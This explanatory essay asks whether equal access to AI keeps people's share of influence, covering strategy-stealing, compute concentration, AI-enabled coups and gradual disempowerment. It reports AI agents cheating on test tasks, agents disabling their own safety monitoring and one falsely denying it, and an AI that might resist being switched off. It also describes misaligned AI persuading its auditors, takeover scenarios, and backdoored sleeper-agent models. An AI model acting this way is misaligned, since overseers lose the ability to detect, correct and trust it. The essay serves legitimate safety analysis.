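In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 test scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The models that cheated least were also among the most capable, so buyers don't have to give up capability to get an agent that rarely cheats. But Gemini 4 Neon, which Google also made, cheated in only 8% of runs, so customers can't tell from the maker alone how often an agent will cheat.

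How much these rates matter depends on what a cheat costs and on how many the owner catches. Let f be the share of runs in which the agent is faithful, b the benefit of each of those runs, h the harm from a cheat that nobody catches, and q the share of cheats that the owner catches in time. If a caught cheat costs nothing, the agent is worth using as long as

h/b < f / ((1 − f)(1 − q))

The table gives this limit for the tracker's results, first for an owner who checks nothing and then for one who catches nine out of ten cheats.

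| Model | Runs with cheating | Greatest tolerable harm, no checks | Greatest tolerable harm, 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 124 times the benefit | 1,240 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 23 times | 234 times |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 12 times | 115 times |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.96 times | 9.6 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.59 times | 5.9 times |

For routine office work, the three best models pass easily even without checks, since a skipped step in a spreadsheet rarely does twelve times as much harm as a finished one does good. An agent with access to a company's bank accounts or a country's power grid could do thousands of times more harm than one task is worth, so even the best model fails there without very good checks. The real limits are probably higher than those in the table, because test scenarios have to give the agent a chance to cheat, and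 most ordinary tasks offer fewer chances.

OpenAI's reports show that agents have gone beyond their instructions in real work as well. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. A few days later, OpenAI described two newer cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so.

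OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Nineteen cases are very few for a company whose agents do so much work, and none is evidence that an agent had long-term aims of the kind Christiano describes. The cases involving monitoring are still the most worrying, because owners rely on monitoring to catch all other misbehavior. In the formula, an agent that weakens monitoring lowers q for every later task.

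Barak and Edelman reasonably think that people can check work they couldn't do themselves, because verifying a solution is often much easier than finding it. Physicists needed centuries to discover quantum mechanics, but universities now teach it to undergraduates. The difference in difficulty helps most with work such as proofs, where a person or a simple program can check every step. It helps much less with a strategy, because by Barak and Edelman's definition nobody can assess a strategy's value until it has run for years. A chief executive could ask one AI to review another's advice, but two models often make the same mistakes, and a reviewer with bad aims might approve bad advice on purpose.

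Delegated access is therefore useful only to the extent that the agent is faithful to its owner and the owner can check that it is. An AI system pursuing its own aims has less of this problem. It doesn't have to verify its own loyalty, though it would have to trust any other AI systems it employed. But it has a disadvantage that people don't, because Grace points out that employers have reason to avoid agents whose values they can't verify, even when those agents do the work just as well, so an AI that wanted influence would have to earn trust or manage without it.

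How much that handicap matters depends on how carefully people choose what to delegate. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, people with similar resources can match any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence. This requires their own AI systems to carry out the matching strategy faithfully. A firm could meet that condition by giving its AI agents only work it could check, but it would have to leave the rest to people or to a less cautious competitor.

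## Whether equal access to AI gives people an equal share of influence

Suppose people solve the problem of faithfulness, so that their AI systems do what their owners want and are as capable as any misaligned one. People might still lose some of the share of influence they started with, because rivals with the same abilities don't always get the same results. For example, two countries with identical missiles are not equally safe if one country has its whole population in a single city.

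### Ninety-nine groups against one

The main argument that people would keep their share comes from the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* describes a game in which n players divide a fixed prize, representing influence over the future. Each player chooses an action, and the players' shares depend on all the actions and on some unknown fact about the world. Shares are never negative and always add up to one. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares, so the rules favour no player.

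Now suppose 100 players have equal resources, where one is a misaligned AI and the other 99 are groups of people. If each group chooses its actions in the same way as the AI, the players are interchangeable, so each can expect 1% of the prize and people together can expect 99%. People don't need to know the unknown fact, because it affects all the players alike. In general, for any whole number k above one, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize.

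This guarantee is weaker for small majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players can count on only half the prize, because 60% is less than two thirds, and it may get less than 60%. For example, suppose five players each choose red or blue, and then each player in the larger group pays a dollar to each player in the smaller one. Two players who always choose different colours gain at least a dollar between them whatever the other three do, so the other three, who are 60% of the players, lose at least a dollar.

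Minorities have no useful guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, each player names a number from 1 to k, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. A majority can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. An outsider has a one in k chance of guessing that number, so with a thousand numbers the majority can expect at least 99.9% of the prize. The argument is therefore reassuring if people start with 99% of resources but alarming if they start with 40%.

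### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this reasoning to the real world. According to the paper, the reasoning holds only if, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a comparable strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, as they can with money but not with a warehouse full of paperclips. This matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

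The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Christiano pictures people's AI finding a good plan by the same procedure a misaligned AI would use, not by watching the misaligned AI and copying its moves. If a misaligned AI could get rich by trading shares, an aligned one could trade in the same way and pay the profits into a different bank account.

Some strategies are harder to match. Taylor notes that the best way to gather resources depends on one's situation, since a plan for a company with a harbour is useless to one in the mountains. People would have to copy the AI's way of turning a situation into a plan, and she wasn't sure how they could do that. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's post, adds that people may not understand the AI's strategy, or may understand it but be unable to carry it out. A Go player can know that DeepMind's program AlphaGo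 searches through huge numbers of possible moves but be unable to do the same. Equal access to AI removes much of the difficulty of carrying out a strategy, because the player can have a machine do the searching.

Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and looks for ways it could fail. In a poll attached to his post, 23 readers estimated the chance that it is close enough to the truth to act on, and their median answer was 28%. They were volunteers with a strong interest in the subject, so the figure mainly shows that many people who know the idea well doubt it.

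### When one side grows faster

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares a misaligned AI to a Ponzi scheme. People hand over some of their money by mistake and can't get it back. They lose only what they handed over, unless the scheme's money then grows faster than theirs. In the essay's example, the AI triples its resources every year while people double theirs.

If the AI starts with 1 unit and people with 99, the AI gains on them by a factor of 1.5 a year. The two sides are equal after

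ln 99 / ln 1.5 ≈ 11.3 years

| Years | AI's resources | People's resources | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 5 | 243 | 3,168 | 7% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 101,376 | 37% |
| 15 | 14.3 million | 3.2 million | 82% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 104 million | 97% |

People get richer throughout, and after 20 years they have a million times what they started with. That is enough if they only want to eat well, but they will lose any auction for land or chips in which the AI bids against them.

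Narrowing the difference in growth delays the AI's catching up much more than a bigger head start does. If people began with 999 units instead of 99, the AI would catch up less than six years later. If they began with 99 but the AI gained on them by 10% a year instead of 50%, it would need 48 years to catch up.

Nothing can triple every year for two decades, and intelligence alone may not give the AI such an edge. Grace's essay for AI Impacts cites very rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, allies and a good reputation also help people gain influence. But her figures, like the Swedish army's test scores, are limited because they cover only people.

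The two sides could also grow at different rates with the same AI. If both can triple whatever they invest each year, but people spend a third of their resources on other things, people's resources only double (3 × 2/3 = 2). That is enough to produce the table above.

### Eleven ways to fall behind

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, which share a few causes. He thinks the most important cause is that aligned AI may be harder to build than unaligned AI. If every sufficiently clever AI wanted paperclips, for example, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Companies and bureaucracies can also come to pursue goals that the people in them don't share. Christiano worries less about this, because a large company uses most of its power to pay wages and dividends to people.

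People also need food, clean air and safety. A misaligned AI that needed none of these could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the natural world, and people couldn't make the same threat in return. They might be able to threaten the power stations and chip factories that the AI would depend on. People also want many things besides long-run influence, such as holidays and comfortable homes, while an AI might invest everything it had in long-run influence.

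Christiano regards that last difference as a one-time loss, in which people who care less about the distant future start with less influence and then keep pace. This is right if they set aside a fund at the beginning and never spend from it. But if they spend part of everything they own each year, as in the growth example, the loss keeps growing.

Manipulation is another cause of unequal influence. If an aligned AI aims to do whatever Paul wants, an enemy can change what Paul wants instead of killing him. Some aims are also easier to argue for than others, which gives the people who hold them an advantage wherever public opinion matters.

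Other failures arise because the total that people and AI systems are dividing is not fixed. Someone who cares little about a ruined world can win concessions by threatening to ruin it, or take risks that others wouldn't. Lukas Finnveden, who sorted Christiano's list in a comment, adds that a small group has little reason to contribute to preventing extinction, since it benefits just as much when larger groups contribute. People may also quarrel among themselves, and 99 groups with different aims would have trouble acting together against an AI with a single set of aims.

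Finally, some aims are easier to pursue than others. Developers can train an AI to raise quarterly profits more easily than to give people good lives, because they can measure profits. A simple aim is also easier for many parties to unite behind. And some aims don't outlast the people who hold them. A sixteenth-century nobleman with precise wishes for the twenty-first century could not make his descendants share them. Christiano isn't very troubled by this, since his own values exist only because earlier generations gave way to later ones. The remaining item on the list, influence over simulated worlds, is too speculative to say which side it would favour.

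### An AI that defers to people

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in the comments that even an excellent AI will inherit its user's mistakes if it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. A user may overlook a resource that takes decades to become valuable, or reject a good plan because it is too subtle to follow. The user's AI will defer to that judgment, while a misaligned AI is not limited by a user's judgment.

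He gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The person can see that the program is getting better positions but can't do anything about it except let another program choose every move.

Christiano replied that users can give much broader instructions than Wei Dai had in mind. A user could tell an AI to make money and keep the user in control of the business and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company. The AI could then plan as well as any rival and ask later what the money is for. If the user believed rivals were gathering more useful resources, the AI would gather those too.

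Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow instructions when he argued that such an AI would be safe and on broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano answered that he had always meant what users would want after careful reflection. Under that definition, an AI that believed, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running might resist being switched off. Christiano agreed that it might be wise to make AI systems accept correction even where people would on reflection prefer otherwise.

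His reply seems right about ability, since a person who gives an AI broad instructions needn't be slower or less cunning than a misaligned AI. But that person is like the chess player who has stopped choosing moves. The AI gives them access to a strategy they may not understand, and an off switch helps them only if they can tell when to use it.

### Where attack is cheaper than defence

In some contests, better AI on both sides may change very little. Grace imagines trials where the prosecutors and defence lawyers are all brilliant AIs and verdicts stay much the same. The result is different when one side only has to destroy something.

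Consider a defender with n separate targets, each of which costs r times as much to protect as an attacker would spend on breaking it. The attacker can put a whole budget into one target. The defender doesn't know which one it will be and has to protect them all, which takes

n × r

times the attacker's budget. If protection costs the same as attack, people with 99 times the AI's resources can protect 99 targets. If it costs ten times as much, they can protect nine. A large country has thousands of hospitals, waterworks and electrical substations. Taylor's theorem doesn't rule out this result, because the prize in her game never shrinks, whereas nobody gains a share of a waterworks that no longer exists.

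Defenders have better prospects in software, where they can copy a repair to every computer that runs the same program. They may also be able to rule out whole classes of attack. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that many programs share). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) notes that such proofs used to be too expensive for almost everyone. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

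Ordinary testing tries a limited number of inputs, and an attacker needs only one that the testers missed. An input of 100 bytes can take more than 10^240 different values, so nobody can test them all. A proof shows that the program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing the computer's memory, for every input up to a stated size.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that a small program, itself verified, checks each proof and rejects any that are invalid, and the AI then has to try again. People can therefore use Claude's full speed here without reading the 180 million lines or depending on its honesty, which is possible in very few other kinds of work.

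According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 places where test programs pass data to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. A program that never crashes can still pay the wrong person if its designers wrote the wrong rules. Attackers also have AI, and Anthropic warns that it can now easily find and exploit bugs. In this project, Claude found some bugs that people had missed for years.

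Even so, an attacker, however clever, gains nothing by searching for a kind of bug that a proof has ruled out. If such proofs become routine, equal access to AI could favour defenders in much of computing. But in biology, nobody can prove that a human body will resist every virus, and a vaccine has to be given to billions of people individually.

### Persuading the people in charge

An attacker who can't break into a computer can still try to persuade someone to give them access. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had researched the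 issues and could win £1,000. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

Speed explains most of the AI's advantage over the debaters. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more opinions changed, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

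People could use AI persuaders of their own, and two equally persuasive ones might cancel each other out. But in a conflict with a misaligned AI, its arguments can change people's minds, while people may have no way to change its aims. People also resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to an AI. Geoff Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less, because they saw little chance of persuading it, and were persuaded more.

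The evidence suggests that AI persuades people much less in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Most people don't choose to have openly persuasive conversations with AI. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use it. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again five to ten months later.

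This is less reassuring about control of AI than about elections. A misaligned AI might need to convince only the few people who audit it or set its permissions, and their job requires them to read its arguments. Even if they changed their minds a few months later, they might already have approved something irreversible.

Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that influence could concentrate even if all users had equal access. If every campaign used the same few models, the developers could decide which positions those models would argue for.

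### Control without ownership

AI systems have a large handicap because they own nothing unless people let them. Grace describes a future in which many AI systems want power, but they can't hold property or vote, nobody pays them, and most people distrust them. If the AI in the growth example started with no resources, tripling them every year would still leave it with none.

Grace herself sees weak points in this protection. Persuasive AI systems might present themselves as an oppressed minority, and people might willingly give them rights and power. An AI that writes advertisements for a client could also do the job well while slipping in material that slightly serves its own aims.

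A more basic objection is that people can own something without controlling it. In 1250 the Mamluks, soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt had bought as slaves, killed the sultan and took over the country. In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades, and do much of the policing, including monitoring other AI systems. People might legally own them all, but he thought the systems would probably succeed if they all wanted to take power from people.

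He expected AI systems to reach that position even if things went well, in which case they wouldn't try to take power. He also thought people would probably have been all right if every system built with the methods of 2023 had turned against them at once. AI systems run far more of the world's business today, though still much less than in his scenario. Legal ownership protects people as long as courts, banks and police enforce it, so it protects them less as AI systems take over enforcement.

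The starting shares in Taylor's argument therefore depend on whether one counts what AI systems legally own, which is nothing, or what they operate, in which case misaligned systems could start with far more than 1%. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized Christiano's post, found it hard to see how people with aligned AI would come to hold 99% of resources while a misaligned AI held the rest. He worried more that people would fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, in which case he expected misaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. People would then be the minority in Taylor's game and could no longer count on keeping even their remaining share.

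## Which people hold the advantages

The 99 human groups in Taylor's game all start with equal resources. In reality, a few companies in a few countries own most of the machines, so an advantage that humans could in principle share with AI can still be unavailable to almost everyone.

### Who has the compute

Compute is easier to measure than most kinds of power, because it consists of expensive chips in large buildings. The amount someone has also determines how many copies of a model they can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. Per person, the United States has about 30 times as much as China and 75 times as much as the rest of the world.

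People elsewhere can rent American machines over the internet, so use of the machines is less concentrated in the United States than the machines themselves. But their access depends on the US government. In *China has subverted the AI race*, Cain (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and that a US export-control order then suspended access until 1 July. A foreign firm that relied on the model would have had to find a replacement or wait.

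China has plenty of electricity, but US export controls have limited its supply of chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye worked out how much heat the equipment could remove, and from that how many chips the buildings could run. They estimated a capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for comparing AI chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, but even the highest figure is an eighth of Colossus 2. They found just two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

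Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China in compute at nine to one, while Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at about seven to one. With nine times the compute, a country can run about nine times as many AI workers, but its research speeds up much less because research doesn't divide neatly among copies. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5.

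Ownership within the industry is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The companies that make the best-known models often own very little. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Anthropic has rented a whole data centre from xAI, a competitor.

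This separation between owners and users gives each side some power over the other, but it may not last. Epoch AI offers a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would then use about 80% of the total within five years. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

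### Who gets the newest models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by some months. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months. In November 2026 Freedom Frequency estimated that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. That is a rough guide to the present gap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

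Developers have their own models before outsiders can examine them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If a laboratory has a model for three months before release, and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, people who rely on open weights are nine months behind the laboratory's staff.

Some outsiders also get access before others. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the broad release of its Astra model in September, it planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Cain describes a voluntary framework, mostly classified, that would give the US government 30 days to examine new models before their public release. Both arrangements have good safety reasons behind them, but they give the public access later than the developer's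 staff, the government and approved customers.

A seven-month delay in getting new AI agents can matter a great deal. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in March, OpenAI's agents completed 13% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and in October they completed 35%. Someone still using March's agents in October would have finished little more than a third as many. But part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

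People with access to the same model differ in how much of it they can afford. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000. World output per person is about $14,000 a year, which would pay for less than six days of that usage. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but an outsider working the same way would have to pay the list price.

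That money buys each researcher an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and some of the same staff complained about low-quality "AI slop". Usage has nevertheless grown very quickly, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which measured it at customers' prices. Growth at that rate can't continue for long, since another year of it would bring the daily figure to nearly $10 million per researcher.

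### The December disclosure

People with early access to a model also get early access to discoveries made with it. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so anyone able to recognize them could have found them earlier.

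The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms, published their methods or given the exact dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the companies and US officials coordinated their response after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

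Anthropic had published its earlier findings. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers without endangering anyone. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now, and explaining them could help attackers before defenders had time to switch, so the secrecy is reasonable. But it also means that the public has to trust a small group of people whose work it can't check.

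A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to show who gains from an early warning. If information has to stay secret for x years, replacing the old cryptography takes y years, and attackers will be able to break it in z years, the information is at risk when

x + y > z

The rule adds x because attackers can record encrypted messages today and read them later. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A water company might need five years to do the same. If outsiders rediscover the weaknesses in two years, and the weaknesses let attackers read messages (which Anthropic and OpenAI have neither confirmed nor denied), the water company would spend three years sending messages that others can read. Everyone received the public warning on the same day, but it is more useful to organisations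 with many engineers.

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others will too. Both companies make this point, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Such a secret may therefore give its holders an advantage for months rather than decades. Nothing published suggests that either company has used the weaknesses against anyone. But a less scrupulous group that could read other people's messages or forge their signatures could do a lot of damage in a few months.

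### How far AI has spread

The evidence for wide access is also strong. More than a billion people, roughly one in eight, use AI, and many of them pay nothing. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. At that rate, a village school may be able to afford what only large companies could afford a few years earlier. The newest abilities stay expensive, though, and the outcome of competition for customers, jobs or territory depends on what rivals have at the time.

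Experiments on whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more have given mixed results. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and scored 18% higher, and the weakest writers improved most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose software suggested replies. The suggestions helped workers solve 15% more problems an hour on average, but the best and most experienced workers became only slightly faster and did slightly worse work.

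Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the opposite when they gave a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp to some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The adviser made no difference on average, but owners who had been doing well improved their results by 15% or more, while the results of those who had been doing badly fell by close to 10%. This is probably because the tasks differ. A beginner can use a suggested reply to a customer as it stands, which brings them closer to the expert, but business advice helps only owners who can tell which parts of it suit their shop.

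As agents take over whole jobs, differences in skill may matter less and differences in money more, because anyone can hand a job to an agent but only some people can pay for a thousand agents. These studies also measure how well people work, not how much influence they have. A support worker who answers more customers per hour has no more say in how the company treats its workers.

### Coups that need few accomplices

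Inequality in wealth or tools can last for centuries without anyone seizing power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could make seizing power easier. They note that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and that machines with few operators could remove this need. They describe three ways a small group could exploit this.

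The simplest way for a head of government to seize power with AI is to openly order that the AI systems in the army and civil service obey the leader above all else. As these systems replace soldiers and officials, fewer people remain who might refuse an illegal order. Eventually the leader can cancel an election and have the AI systems enforce the decision.

An AI model's loyalty can also be secret. An executive or a few engineers at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its customers. The model could then help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. If governments bought the later models for police and military work, the systems could act together at a chosen moment for people who hold no public office.

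Some people may also gain an advantage through exclusive access to the most capable AI. If AI automates research on AI, the leading company may pull far ahead of everyone else. Whoever controls that company could then have weapons designs, hacking tools and strategic advice that no rival could match, at least for a time.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. So developers can hide a harmful habit in a model, although it would be much harder to create a lasting loyalty to particular people that passes from one model to the next.

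The Rundown AI cites an assessment in which METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's performance on well-defined tasks was improving at 1.9 times its historical rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. If one company had exclusive access to that help and a rival progressed at the old rate, the leader would gain 0.9 months every month, and a six-month lead would grow to almost 17 months in a year. However, METR's range runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and the assessment was not a controlled experiment. Rivals also use AI to speed up their research, so the lead would probably grow more slowly.

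The main objection is that a coup needs force, and armies adopt new technology slowly. A company with a lead of six months or even a year could not equip an army before others caught up. A coup that relies on AI systems' open or secret loyalties doesn't need such a lead, but it could work only after governments had given machines control of much of their armed force. Careful governments could stop well before that point, or buy from several suppliers so that no single one controlled enough weapons for a coup.

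The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup usually join the side they expect to win, so plotters try to make success look certain, for example by seizing a radio station. A group with only a few armed machines could therefore succeed without replacing the army if it convinced everyone else that resistance was hopeless.

### States that don't need their citizens' work

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a slower danger that requires no conspiracy. They compare advanced AI to oil. A state funded by oil can neglect its people because it doesn't need their taxes. They argue that if AI did most of the work, governments and companies would have the same reason to stop investing in people.

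In their account, companies first stop hiring junior staff, whose tasks are easiest to automate, and then replace people higher up. As wages lose importance, the state gets more of its revenue from the companies that own the AI systems. Schools, health care and roads stop paying for themselves. When governments neglect these things, citizens can no longer pressure them by striking or withholding taxes, because neither would cost the state much.

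AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to educate its citizens. Suppose a child's education costs the state $150,000 and the state collects 30% of whatever extra income it leads to. The state breaks even if the education adds $500,000 to the child's lifetime earnings. If AI reduced that gain to $200,000, the state would recover only $60,000, and a government that cared only about revenue would stop funding it.

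The best objection to the argument is that real governments also care about votes. Rich democracies spend around 8% of national income on public pensions, although most pensioners no longer work. Pensioners keep the money because they vote. Drago and Laine's argument is therefore strongest for states where elections are already weak. In democracies, it also requires that people lose their political rights after losing their economic value. That could happen, since workers often won the vote when states needed their labour and their service in wars, but it might not, because rights can outlast the conditions that produced them.

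The evidence behind the comparison with oil is also disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries rich in oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross later replied that the harmful effect appeared only from about 1980, after governments had taken control of the oil from foreign companies, which would mean that who owns the oil matters more than the oil itself.

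Norway discovered large oil fields in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had competitive elections, honest officials and strong trade unions when the oil money arrived. For AI, this suggests that protections work best if people establish them while the state still needs their work. The example is encouraging, but Norway had years to plan before the revenue became large, and oil never replaced its workforce.

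### When owners lose control too

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even the winners in both of these accounts might eventually lose control. They point out that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and stories need writers and readers. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI system ever plans to take power.

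In rough outline, a company replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper, then replaces managers because people can't keep up with AI staff. Competitors have to do the same. The companies use AI to lobby for laws that suit them, and officials rely on AI to write those laws. AI also produces more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions about these changes. Each change makes the next one easier, and people who try to resist in one area find they have lost influence in the others.

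An owner can still insist on human control, but the company will grow more slowly. Suppose two people own equally valuable companies. One lets AI run everything, and the company grows 30% a year. The other has people review every important decision, and the company grows 20% a year. The second owner's share of their combined wealth falls from half to 31% after ten years and 17% after twenty. The first owner then has most of the wealth but makes none of the decisions, and can't start making them without falling behind some third company.

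The most persuasive objection is that faithful AI systems could help people avoid this. If owners asked their AI whether they were losing control, it would tell them, and it could help them agree on common rules. People have solved similar problems before. Factories that employed children had lower costs than those that didn't, until laws removed that advantage. The example also assumes fierce competition. A company with few rivals can afford to keep people in charge, so the concentration that makes coups easier could make gradual disempowerment less likely.

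Kulveit and colleagues would reply that laws against child labour came from governments that needed their citizens' support. Their argument depends on several institutions changing together, because a government still under human control could restrain the companies, and independent newspapers could warn voters, so it is the least certain of the three accounts. The change it describes would also be the hardest to detect while it was happening, because every step would look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency, whereas a coup is obvious.

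### What the remedies assume

The proposed remedies depend on different things going right, and some of them work against one another.

| Remedy | What it assumes | When it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access to strong models | People can turn access into bargaining power, and defences keep up with misuse | When owners have thousands of times more compute than ordinary users |
| Shared ownership of compute | Courts and elections continue to protect the shares | When the state no longer needs its citizens |
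| Rules on loyalty and transparency | Outsiders can discover what developers have trained into a model | When the plotters control the inspectors |
| Restrictions on dangerous models | Those who keep access are trustworthy, and nobody soon publishes an equally strong model | When open-weight models are only months behind |

Wide access is the natural way to counter a group with exclusive abilities. If many companies, courts, newspapers and opposition parties have strong AI, they have a better chance of noticing a plot and resisting it. But wide access also gives strong AI to more competitors, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition drives the owners to give up control. A policy that makes a coup less likely could therefore speed up gradual disempowerment, unless rules on human oversight apply to everyone.

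Shared ownership addresses Drago and Laine's worry more directly, because people who own part of the machinery have an income even if nobody wants their labour. Equal shares would be small at present. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s. That is one for every 400 people, or about three and a half minutes of chip time per person per day. But the supply is growing quickly, and most people would probably rent out their share rather than use it.

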